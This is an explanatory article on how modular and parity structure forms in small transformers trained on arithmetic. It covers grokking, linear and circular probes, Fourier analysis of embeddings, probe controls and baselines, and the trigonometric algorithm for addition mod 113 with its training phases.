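# How modular and parity structure forms in transformers early in training on arithmetic

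## Background: remainders, parity, transformers and grokking

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind present-day language models. Researchers also train very small transformers only on arithmetic, because they know every right answer in advance and can often list every possible question. In many of these experiments, the network learns to represent a simple fact about a number, such as whether it is even or what remainder it leaves on division, while many of its answers are still wrong. Its answers may become correct much later, sometimes quite suddenly.

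### Residues and the circle

The residue of an integer n modulo m, written n mod m, is the remainder when n is divided by m. For example, 17 mod 5 is 2, because 17 is three fives with 2 left over. If k divides m, then n mod m determines n mod k, so a number that is 6 mod 8 must be 2 mod 4 and 0 mod 2.

Modular addition is the task of predicting (a + b) mod p from a and b, where p is usually prime. For example, when p = 7, 2 + 3 gives 5, but 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Since counting returns to 0 after 6, the residues 0 to 6 can be pictured as seven marks on a clock face, with n at the angle 2πn/7. Adding 4 then turns the hand four sevenths of a circle from any starting point. From 5, it passes 6, 0 and 1 and stops at 2.

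The seven residues mod 7 can be arranged around a circle in more than one order. If each residue n is placed at the angle 2πkn/7 with k = 2, counting from 0 to 6 and back to 0 takes two full turns, and the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Adding a fixed number is still a rotation by a fixed angle. The whole number k is the frequency, and a network can use several frequencies at once. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this in transformers trained on addition mod 113, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

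### Two meanings of parity

An integer's parity is whether it is even or odd, which is its residue mod 2. The parities of a and b determine the parity of a + b, but not the parity of its residue mod an odd p, because each subtraction of p flips the parity. For example, 5 + 4 = 9 is odd, but its residue mod 7 is 2, which is even.

Sparse parity is a different task. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on a fixed subset of positions that the learner is never told. If the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, the string 10110 has three ones among them, so the answer is "odd". Flipping the second bit changes nothing; flipping the third reverses the answer. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write each bit as +1 or −1, which turns the label into a product over the hidden subset S:

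χ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} x_i

This is hard because a nearly correct guess does no better than any other wrong guess. On random strings, a guess that gets all but one of the hidden positions right still agrees with the label exactly half the time, like any other wrong guess. With 40 bits and 3 hidden positions, there are 9,880 subsets to choose from, and the labels don't show which wrong guesses are close.

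Results for one kind of parity may not hold for the other. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studies both. Its main task is to decide whether two integers have the same parity, and a second task is sparse parity. Earlier work on sparse parity and modular addition had found measurable internal progress well before models gave good answers. The 2026 paper adapted those measures to the integer task, where the earliest useful signal came only about 50 epochs (passes through the training set) before performance improved on unseen examples.

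### From tokens to an answer

A transformer reads tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. It uses a table to convert each token into a learned vector, called its embedding. The vectors go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives each position a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. At the end, a linear map called the unembedding converts the last hidden state into one score per possible answer, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

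The network of Nanda and colleagues is small. Its input has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign. Each embedding is a list of 128 numbers, and the single layer has four parallel attention operations and an MLP with 512 units. The network produces the 113 scores at the equals sign's position.

That design has a single stack and is usually called decoder-only. An encoder-decoder has two stacks. The encoder reads the whole input and produces hidden states. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using those hidden states and the tokens it has already written. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado, 2026) uses an encoder-decoder because it divides naturally into a part that represents the number and a part that produces the answer.

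The second part is the readout, whose size depends on where the model is divided. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) treats only the final linear layer as the readout, so it can only weigh and add what the last hidden state already contains. Gomezjurado's readout is an entire decoder, whose layers can do a good deal of arithmetic. A "slow readout" therefore implies much less about the representation in Gomezjurado's case, because the decoder may still have to learn much of the calculation.

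### Training, seeds and weight decay

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the network answers a batch of examples, a loss function measures how little probability it gave the right answers, and the optimizer adjusts every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to examine what the network represented at each stage.

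A seed is the number that determines a training run's random initial weights, random data order, or both. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks on ten relabelled versions of addition mod 97. All 30 eventually generalized, but the seed accounted for about 93 percent of the variance in when they did so, which makes the timing of a single run weak evidence for any general claim.

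Weight decay is a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In a common form, with learning rate η, decay strength λ and the optimizer's own update direction g, the new value of a weight w is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Nanda and colleagues set the learning rate η to 0.001 and the weight decay λ to 1, so weight decay removes a thousandth of every weight at each step. Without gradients from the loss to counteract this, a weight falls to about 37 percent of its size in 1,000 steps. Over a long run, this steadily penalizes any solution that needs large weights.

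### Numbers as symbols and numbers as digits

Experiments on arithmetic present numbers in two different ways. In the modular tasks, each residue is normally one token, and nothing about the token for 5 marks it as odd or as the neighbour of 6. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, point out that multiplying nonzero residues mod a prime p is, up to renaming, the same task as adding mod p − 1. For p = 5, the residues 1, 2, 4 and 3 equal 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ mod 5, so multiplying them adds the exponents mod 4. A network given only arbitrary symbols cannot tell the two tasks apart, and any order its embeddings acquire must come from training.

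The alternative is to write the number as a string of digits in some base. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) gives transformers pairs of integers in this form. The number 160 becomes 1, 6, 0 in base 10, 4, 2, 4 in base 6, and the two tokens 5 and 10 in base 30. Some divisibility properties can then be read directly from the input. In base 10, for example, the last digit alone determines whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10.

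In Gomezjurado's task, the one-step Collatz problem, the network must output n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. In base 8, 80 is written 120, and its last digit gives the residue mod 8, hence also mod 4 and mod 2. In base 3, 80 is written 2222, and its parity depends on the sum of all four digits. Finding integer parity in the hidden states of a base-8 model therefore shows little by itself, since the model may have just passed along its last input token. In a model with one token per number, the same finding would mean that the model had learned parity during training.

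### The discovery of grokking

Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022. They treated a binary operation as a table, trained a transformer on some of the cells, and tested it on the rest. In their best-known run, they trained it on half of all the equations for division mod 97. They generally used a two-layer decoder-only transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting embeddings.

The network got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-out equations until about 100,000 steps, and its held-out accuracy came close to perfect only near one million. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so ordinary practice would have stopped the run long before then.

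The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when about 25 to 30 percent of the data was used for training, removing another one percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With plentiful data, the training and held-out curves rose more or less together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, helping more than most other changes they tried. Whether it is necessary seems to depend on the setup. The million-step run generalized without weight decay, which Power and colleagues left out to show how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues, training on 30 percent of the pairs for addition mod 113, saw grokking at around 10,000 epochs with weight decay and no grokking without regularization.

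The 2022 paper also contains an early observation of modular structure. Power and colleagues took networks that had generalized and projected their output-layer vectors into two dimensions. For modular addition, some of the plots showed the numbers arranged in a circle, with residues mod 8 visible in the arrangement. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. But the plots were made after training, so they don't show when the circle formed.

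### What counts as grokking

In the strict sense, grokking occurs when a network fits its training examples but keeps failing held-out ones for a long time before it generalizes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as training accuracy becoming near-perfect much earlier than test accuracy does. In ordinary overfitting, according to the textbook, training accuracy improves while test accuracy gets worse, without the later rise to near-perfect test accuracy.

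Researchers still have to choose how large the gap must be to count as grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, say that the definition "is not strict", and that researchers tend to see a run as more grokking-like when the gap is longer, the training fit closer to perfect and the final jump more abrupt. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, count epochs from 99 percent training accuracy to 98 percent held-out accuracy, and treat a delay of zero as no grokking. They set the held-out threshold lower to avoid counting the many epochs that some runs spend just above 98 percent. By this measure, their smaller transformers often learned modular division with no delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorize the training set, so the task alone does not produce grokking.

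*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) counts a training set as fitted once the right answer has the highest score on every example. The loss can still be large, because it also depends on how confident the network is in those answers. With 31 possible answers, uniform guessing gives a loss of about 3.43, and a network that gets every training example right can have any positive loss below that.

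Many long plateaus are not grokking in the strict sense, because the network has no fixed training set to memorize. Barak and colleagues mostly train on sparse parity with a fresh random batch at every step. Error stays flat for a long time and then drops, but they report strict grokking only in separate experiments with small samples. Charton's transformers also see newly generated pairs throughout training. In one base-1000 run, the training loss was flat for about 100 epochs, after which accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2 percent to 93 percent in five epochs. Charton uses the word "grokked" for such jumps, but says that "no overfitting can happen" in this setting and that the resemblance is the sudden change after stagnation. A memorized solution that blocks a general one may explain the delay in strict grokking, but it cannot explain a plateau on fresh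 data.

### Late formation or late use

Accuracy curves show when a network fits its training examples and when it generalizes, but not when it acquires the features that make generalization possible. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats the acquisition of these features as a distinct event. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the weights that compute the general solution to modular addition form gradually during the plateau, before held-out accuracy rises.

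There are still two possible explanations for the delay. The representation may be unfinished for most of the plateau, so no readout could get good answers from it. Or it may be good enough early on, while the network's own readout continues to rely on something else. Gomezjurado poses this question for encoder-decoders and argues for the second explanation. Chou and colleagues take a position in between, in which the representation improves slowly throughout while the readout adjusts faster and fits the training examples.

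The accounts make different predictions about a checkpoint from the middle of the plateau. Researchers can freeze its hidden states, look for residues with linear probes or Fourier analysis, and test whether a newly fitted readout is more accurate on held-out examples than the network's own. If it is, the hidden states already contained useful structure that the network was not yet using. If it isn't, that structure may not have formed yet, or the new readout may be too simple to extract it.

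## How linear probes and Fourier analysis detect the structure

Both methods analyze a saved checkpoint without changing the network. A linear probe tests whether a linear classifier can predict a number's residue from its embedding. Fourier analysis measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at regular intervals as the number increases. The two methods can give opposite results for the same embeddings, and a positive result from either doesn't show where the structure came from or whether the network uses it.

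### Linear probes

To test whether a checkpoint represents n mod 10, a researcher runs many numbers through the frozen network and saves one vector h for each, together with the correct residue. Logistic regression then learns a weight vector w_r and an offset b_r for each residue r. Given a new vector, the probe computes ten scores,

score_r = w_r · h + b_r

and predicts the residue with the highest one. The researcher keeps some numbers out of the fit and reports the accuracy on those.

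A linear probe's accuracy on the numbers used to fit it can be meaningless. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models and probed their 1,024-dimensional embeddings of the integers 0 to 999. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier fitted to 900 of these embeddings can almost always match any labels, even random ones. The team therefore divided the numbers into ten parts, fitted the probe on nine and tested it on the tenth, using each part once as the test set. They did this with three seeds and averaged the 30 results.

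Raw accuracy is also hard to compare across moduli, because guessing gets half the answers right for n mod 2 and only a tenth for n mod 10. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. When the T residues are equally common,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An accuracy of 55 percent gives a κ of 0.10 for parity and 0.50 for n mod 10. A probe that does worse than guessing gets a negative κ.

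A small neural network can replace the linear classifier as the probe, but the probe may then do part of the calculation itself. Suppose a hidden state contains the parity of a in one direction and the parity of b in another. No linear probe can recover the parity of a + b from those two directions, because the sum is odd exactly when the two parities differ. A probe with one hidden layer can learn to compare the parities, so its success wouldn't show that the transformer had compared them.

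### Circular and sinusoidal probes

A linear probe treats the ten residues as unrelated labels. A circular probe also assumes that they lie around a circle in counting order. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fitted one such probe for each digit of a number. In base b, the target for a digit t is the point

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

and least squares finds the linear map that brings the hidden states closest to their targets. For a new number, the probe applies the map, measures the angle of the resulting point and converts it back into a digit. In base 10, an angle of 105 degrees corresponds to 2.9, so the predicted digit is 3.

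The probes were fitted on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In base 10, they got every digit right for 91 and 92 percent of the test numbers in the two models, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, the figure was below 20 percent. This comparison is a useful control because it changes only the assumed base, keeping the same states and type of probe.

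A circular probe that assumes the residues lie around a circle in counting order can miss structure that a linear probe would find. If a network places residue n at the angle 2π·3n/10, a linear probe can still separate the ten residues. The circular probe fails because no linear map can put them back into counting order.

When each number is a single token with only one embedding, a probe that classifies exact values has no training example for a held-out number's class. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by giving every candidate number a fixed code made of sines and cosines. Their probe learns to match embeddings to these codes, so it can identify numbers it wasn't trained on. It was almost perfectly accurate on most of the language models they tried, while probes that assumed a straight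 number line did worse.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on it, and its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, yet the model made errors on only 0.05 percent of additions. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher assumed the wrong shape for the embeddings.

### The Fourier transform of embeddings

In modular addition, the p residues are the p tokens, so an ordinary probe for n mod p would have a single embedding per class. Fourier analysis avoids this problem because it needs no labels or held-out numbers. It does need the numbers in order. Let e(n) be the embedding of n, for n from 0 to N − 1. Its discrete Fourier transform at frequency ν is

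F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_{n=0}^{N−1} e(n) e^{−2πiνn}

For each coordinate of the embedding, the Fourier transform multiplies the value at each n by a wave that completes ν cycles per step, then sums the products. The products accumulate if the coordinate oscillates at that frequency and largely cancel otherwise. The power at ν, ‖F_ν‖², is the sum of the squared magnitudes of these results over all coordinates. A pattern that repeats every T numbers has a fundamental frequency of 1/T.

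Parity is the simplest case. At frequency 1/2, the wave alternates between +1 and −1, so the sum is the total of the even numbers' embeddings minus the total of the odd numbers'. For even N, the power at this frequency is therefore N/4 times the squared distance between the average even embedding and the average odd one.

A pattern can also repeat every T numbers without being a smooth wave. Its power is then spread over the harmonics of T, which are the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. The total over these harmonics is

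Φ_T = Σ_{ℓ=1}^{T−1} ‖F_{ℓ/T}‖²

For T = 10, the harmonics have periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Because these include period 2, Φ₁₀ can be large even if the embeddings distinguish only even numbers from odd ones. A mod-10 probe on such embeddings could reach 20 percent accuracy, or a κ of 0.11.

Independent random embeddings have the same expected power at every frequency, so researchers look for frequencies with unusually high power. Fu and colleagues divide the power at each frequency by the median over all frequencies, then check for spikes at periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

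### Why Fourier power is necessary but not sufficient

A spike shows that the embeddings contain a repeating pattern, but a probe also needs the residues to be far enough apart. Fu and colleagues worked out how the two are related when T divides N. Let C_r be the set of numbers with residue r, μ_r their average embedding, and μ the average of all the embeddings. The between-class scatter S_B measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and the within-class scatter S_W measures how far individual embeddings lie from their own class average:

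S_B = (1/T) Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) Σ_r Σ_{n∈C_r} (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ

Both are matrices because the spread can differ by direction. The trace of each, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the total spread.

Averaging over a residue class cancels every pattern that does not repeat every T numbers. The class averages therefore depend only on the average embedding and the harmonics of T, and the total between-class spread is

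Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

The power at all other nonzero frequencies, divided by N, is the total within-class spread.

The theorem shows that if Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance. But a large Φ_T does not guarantee that a probe will succeed. For any threshold and any small margin ε, there are embeddings whose Φ_T exceeds the threshold but on which no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε.

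When power at the harmonics is zero, all the class averages coincide, but a linear rule can sometimes still beat chance. Suppose three even numbers have the one-coordinate embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, but a cut at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression fitted to all six would not find this cut, because when equally large classes have the same average, its best fit gives every class the same score. Power at the harmonics is therefore necessary for the usual probe to beat chance.

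To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A(n mod T) + B⌊n/T⌋

Here ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. In the illustration, T = 10, N = 1000 and A = 5, so the last digit of n contributes 5 per unit and the number formed by the remaining digits contributes B per unit. For example, 347 has the embedding 5 × 7 + 34B.

With B = 0.03, that comes to 36.02. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those ending in 8 begin at 40. The ten residues form separate bands, and a linear probe recovers n mod 10 almost perfectly.

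With B = 31, numbers ending in 7 are scattered from 35 to 3,104, and numbers with any other last digit are scattered over a range of the same length. Except at the two ends of the line, every stretch of 31 units contains one number with each last digit. A ten-class linear classifier can cut a line into at most ten intervals, each with a single label. Within an interval, that label is correct for one number in ten, and the nine cuts can add at most nine correct answers. The best possible score is therefore 109 out of 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points above chance.

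| | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier power Φ₁₀ | 206,250 | 206,250 |
| Between-class variance | 206.25 | 206.25 |
| Within-class variance | 0.75 | about 801,000 |
| Best linear accuracy | near 100% | 10.9% |

The power is the same in both cases because B shifts all ten class averages by the same amount and otherwise changes only how widely each class spreads around its average.

In this example, a researcher could still spot the problem from the full spectrum, since the within-class variance appears as power at other frequencies. With many coordinates this no longer works. Power adds up all the coordinates, so it doesn't show whether the repeating pattern and the other variation lie in the same directions. What matters to a probe is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance along a direction. Fu and colleagues show that the highest such ratio, λ, satisfies

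Φ_T / (N(T − 1)s_max) ≤ λ ≤ Φ_T / (N s_min)

where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest within-class variances along any direction. If the within-class variance is very uneven, these bounds are far apart, and the same spectrum is compatible with well-separated residues and with hopelessly mixed ones. This happens in practice: an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had clear Fourier spikes in their experiments while its probes stayed at chance.

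If a checkpoint shows a spike in its Fourier spectrum, a researcher still needs a probe to test whether a linear readout could use that structure. This matters for the dispute about the grokking delay, because a spike midway through the plateau is weaker evidence of a usable representation than a successful probe.

### Untrained baselines

A successful probe shows that a residue is readable from the vectors. Repeating the probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights tests whether training made the residue readable.

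For transformers that read digits, a successful probe may not show that training created the structure. Gomezjurado fitted probes to a trained base-8 encoder, to an untrained copy, and to the raw input digits written as a list of zeros and ones. The probes decoded the residues mod 2, 4, 8 and 16 perfectly from all three. The last base-8 digit determines the residues mod 2, 4 and 8, and the residue mod 16 needs just one more bit from the digit before it. An untrained network passes on both digits well enough for a probe to read them.

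The first digit of the Collatz output was different, because it depends on several input digits. A probe predicted it correctly 60.7 percent of the time from the raw digits, 85.2 percent from the untrained encoder and 93.9 percent from the encoder after 2,000 training steps. Training added 8.7 percentage points, but most of what the probe could read at that stage was already readable from the untrained encoder. Reporting only the 93.9 percent would therefore exaggerate how much the encoder had learned early in training.

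*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on BERT, a language model, with probes on 100 versions of it whose transformer layers have random weights but whose trained embeddings are intact. Using 100 versions matters because a probe may score unusually high or low on any single one, and the spread of scores allows a statistical test. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the later layers contribute.

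Probe scores can be nearly the same for trained and untrained networks even when training has worked. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a network that had learned to construct molecules with desirable properties. For every chemical property tested, its probe score was within 0.036 of an untrained network's. Only the trained network could construct good molecules, so the probes did not detect what it had learned.

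### Control labels

A probe may also learn the task without relying on any structure in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They first trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict those tags. Since the random tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's tag.

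A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random tags "selectivity". It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but it let the probe memorize many more of the random tags.

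A probe can also memorize its labels in modular addition. Say a probe is trained to predict the parity of a from the hidden state for each pair (a, b), then tested on unseen pairs. Each value of a in the test set has probably appeared in the probe's training data with some other b, so the probe can memorize the parity of each number. Training the probe on random labels, fixed for each value of a, would expose this. Holding out some numbers entirely, as Fu and colleagues do, prevents it.

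Control labels cannot replace an untrained baseline. Gomezjurado also fitted classifiers to random labels, and they scored at chance on every representation, including the untrained encoder, from which low residues were perfectly decodable. This control ruled out memorization by the probe, but it could not reveal that the probe was decoding a digit already present in the input.

Selectivity also depends on the model's representations, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on control labels dropped substantially when the same probes ran on a randomly initialized model. Control labels are random, and a probe can memorize them more easily when the vectors identify each word clearly. Selectivity can therefore change between two checkpoints because tokens have become easier or harder to tell apart, even if the feature of interest has not changed.

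### The random-features objection

Untrained networks do well on some probes because a wide random network computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate many others. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that if the random features are rich enough to approximate a target, then with enough of them, some linear readout recovers it to any desired accuracy with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

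Researchers used a simulation to test how many features a small network needs before two hidden quantities can be recovered linearly from those features. The network's inputs were complicated functions of the two quantities. With about 100 features, an untrained network allowed almost perfect recovery, as good as a trained one.

Kutluozen and colleagues then reversed the prediction, using the hidden quantities to predict the features, and measured how much of the features' variance the quantities explained. With 1,024 features, the quantities explained 99 percent of the variance in a network trained with weight decay, 78 percent in one trained without it, and roughly 20 percent in the untrained network. The quantities were readable in the untrained network, but they accounted for little of the variation in its features.

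The gap was clearer in a real vision model, DINOv3. Linear probes explained 88 percent of the variance in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, against 33 percent for an untrained copy. But part of that gap came from using a fixed penalty on large probe weights, which handicaps the untrained features because their useful signal is weaker. Tuning the penalty raised the untrained copy's figure to 66 percent, so a fair comparison requires tuning the probe as carefully for the baseline as for the trained model.

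Kutluozen and colleagues did not test arithmetic. For arithmetic, their objection is strong when the input already contains the residue in an accessible form, as base-8 digits do, but much weaker for embeddings in tasks with one token per number. Untrained embeddings in those tasks give a probe no basis for predicting the parity of numbers it hasn't seen. The controls of Kadlčík and colleagues are consistent with this. Their probes for exact values scored zero both on random vectors and on the real embeddings shuffled among the numbers.

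### Position and pooling

The researcher also has to choose which positions and layers to probe. In a decoder-only model, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so when the input is a, b and an equals sign, the state at a cannot contain a + b. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) therefore probes addition models after each of four layers at the equals sign, where everything needed for the first output token must be available.

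A linear probe can read the state at a single position or the average of the states over positions. Gomezjurado uses the average for the Collatz encoder, but only the last input position for Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model. Even in an untrained copy of Pythia, n mod 2, 4 and 8 could be decoded perfectly from that position. Choosing that position almost guarantees this result, because it holds the last base-8 digit, which determines all three residues.

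Averaging states across positions before probing can improve or worsen the result. In the vision experiments of Kutluozen and colleagues, switching from a single summary token to an average over image patches raised the explained variance for the positions of small animals from 87 to 91 percent, but lowered it for larger figures from 89 to 77 percent. Two studies of the same checkpoint may therefore disagree about when parity appears only because they probed different states.

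A probe fitted in one setting may not work in another. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies a concept that can be measured in two contexts, such as shape among red objects and shape among blue ones. A probe fitted in one context transfers well only if the concept's direction is similar in the other, and this similarity changes during training. A parity probe fitted to the final checkpoint could therefore fail on an earlier one that represents parity along a different direction. Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint avoids this problem.

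### Readable but unused

A network may not use a feature even if training created it. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a hidden state contains the same binary value y twice, as h = (y, y). A probe might read the first coordinate while the rest of the network uses only the second. Deleting the first coordinate would disable the probe without changing the network's answers, even though the network depends on y.

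Jiang found that trained networks also hold such information in more than one direction. In a network that tracked the running parity of a bit string, Jiang deleted the direction a probe used, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe's accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 for the original.

Changing a feature and watching the output is a more direct test. Levy and Geva moved one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit, and asked Llama 3 8B for the number plus 0. The model gave exactly the intended number only 10 to 15 percent of the time and came close in about half of cases. Swapping in a random number would give the intended answer 0.1 percent of the time, so the circle does affect the output. But the probe read the digits far more reliably than the edit changed them, which suggests that the model also represents the number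 in some other form.

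## Fourier analysis of modular addition across training

Nanda and colleagues found a repeating pattern in the embeddings of a transformer trained on addition mod 113 and worked out the model's whole calculation. They tested their account by deleting frequencies, then measured how far the same calculation had progressed at earlier checkpoints. Most later work on how modular structure forms builds on this account or disputes part of it.

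### The trigonometric algorithm

Let w_k = 2πk/p, which is the angle between consecutive residues at frequency k. For each of a few frequencies, the embeddings supply the positions of a and b on a circle:

(x_a, y_a) = (cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a))

(x_b, y_b) = (cos(w_k b), sin(w_k b))

The network then needs the position of a + b on the same circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give it:

cos(w_k(a + b)) = x_a x_b − y_a y_b

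sin(w_k(a + b)) = y_a x_b + x_a y_b

The network never has to subtract p, because going once around the circle leads back to the same point.

The last step gives each possible answer c a score, or logit:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

For each c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants, so a linear layer can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The algorithm's only nonlinear step is multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b.

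Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5 at frequency 1. The angle of 3 is about 154 degrees, which gives the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43). The angle of 5 is about 257 degrees, which gives (−0.22, −0.97). The identities then give

cos: (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin: (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

The point (0.62, 0.78) lies at about 51 degrees, a seventh of a circle, which is the position of 1. The right answer, c = 1, therefore gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each get about 0.62. Adding a second frequency widens the gap:

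| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

### Why a large modulus needs several frequencies

With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong answers. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the neighbouring answers score 0.998. Other frequencies produce the same near-tie with different wrong answers. At frequency 14, for example, a step of 8 residues covers 112/113 of a full turn, so the answers that are off by 8 score 0.998.

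A network could widen the gap by multiplying the wave by a large number. With only one frequency, that number would have to be roughly 10,000 to reach the final loss of Nanda's network, about 0.00000024, and weight decay penalizes the large weights this would require.

Using several frequencies together solves the problem more efficiently, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency can score much lower at another. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 in total and an answer off by 8 would score about 1.4. This larger margin shows why one frequency is not enough, and there are theoretical explanations for why gradient descent settles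 on only a few.

### How the transformer forms the products

The trained embeddings had noticeable Fourier power at six frequencies, but later layers made significant use of only five, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The sixth shows that a Fourier transform can detect structure the network hardly uses.

Some of the multiplication takes place in attention. At the equals sign, each of the four attention heads mixes the vectors for a and b. The weight it gives to a is close to

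0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b))

with a single frequency for each head. The head multiplies this weight by vectors that themselves contain sines and cosines of a and b, which yields the required products. Two heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two both used frequency 42, but their weights varied in opposite directions while their outputs were nearly the same, so the variation cancelled. Together they passed on an amplified copy of the embeddings.

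The MLP computes further products of sines and cosines. For 433 of its 512 units, a polynomial in sines and cosines at one frequency, including products of two of them, explained more than 85 percent of the variance. The map from these units to the scores had only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the waves cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the MLP's activity along those directions.

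To test whether the network depended on this calculation, the team deleted parts of it. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

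Networks trained from four more seeds learned the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, also generalized, but the power in their embeddings was not concentrated in a few frequencies. A network with a diffuse embedding spectrum may therefore still have found a general solution.

### Restricted and excluded loss

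Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They computed the scores for all 113 × 113 pairs and used a two-dimensional Fourier transform to rewrite them as sums of waves in a and b. They then defined two measures.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except the constant term and those that make up cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the key frequencies. It falls as the key frequencies alone become able to produce good answers.

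Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorized answers need not repeat at a few regular intervals, so their power should be spread over the whole spectrum, and deleting a few frequencies should hardly affect them. A rise in excluded loss therefore indicates that the network now relies on the key frequencies even for examples it had already memorized.

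The two measures, together with the ordinary loss, divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

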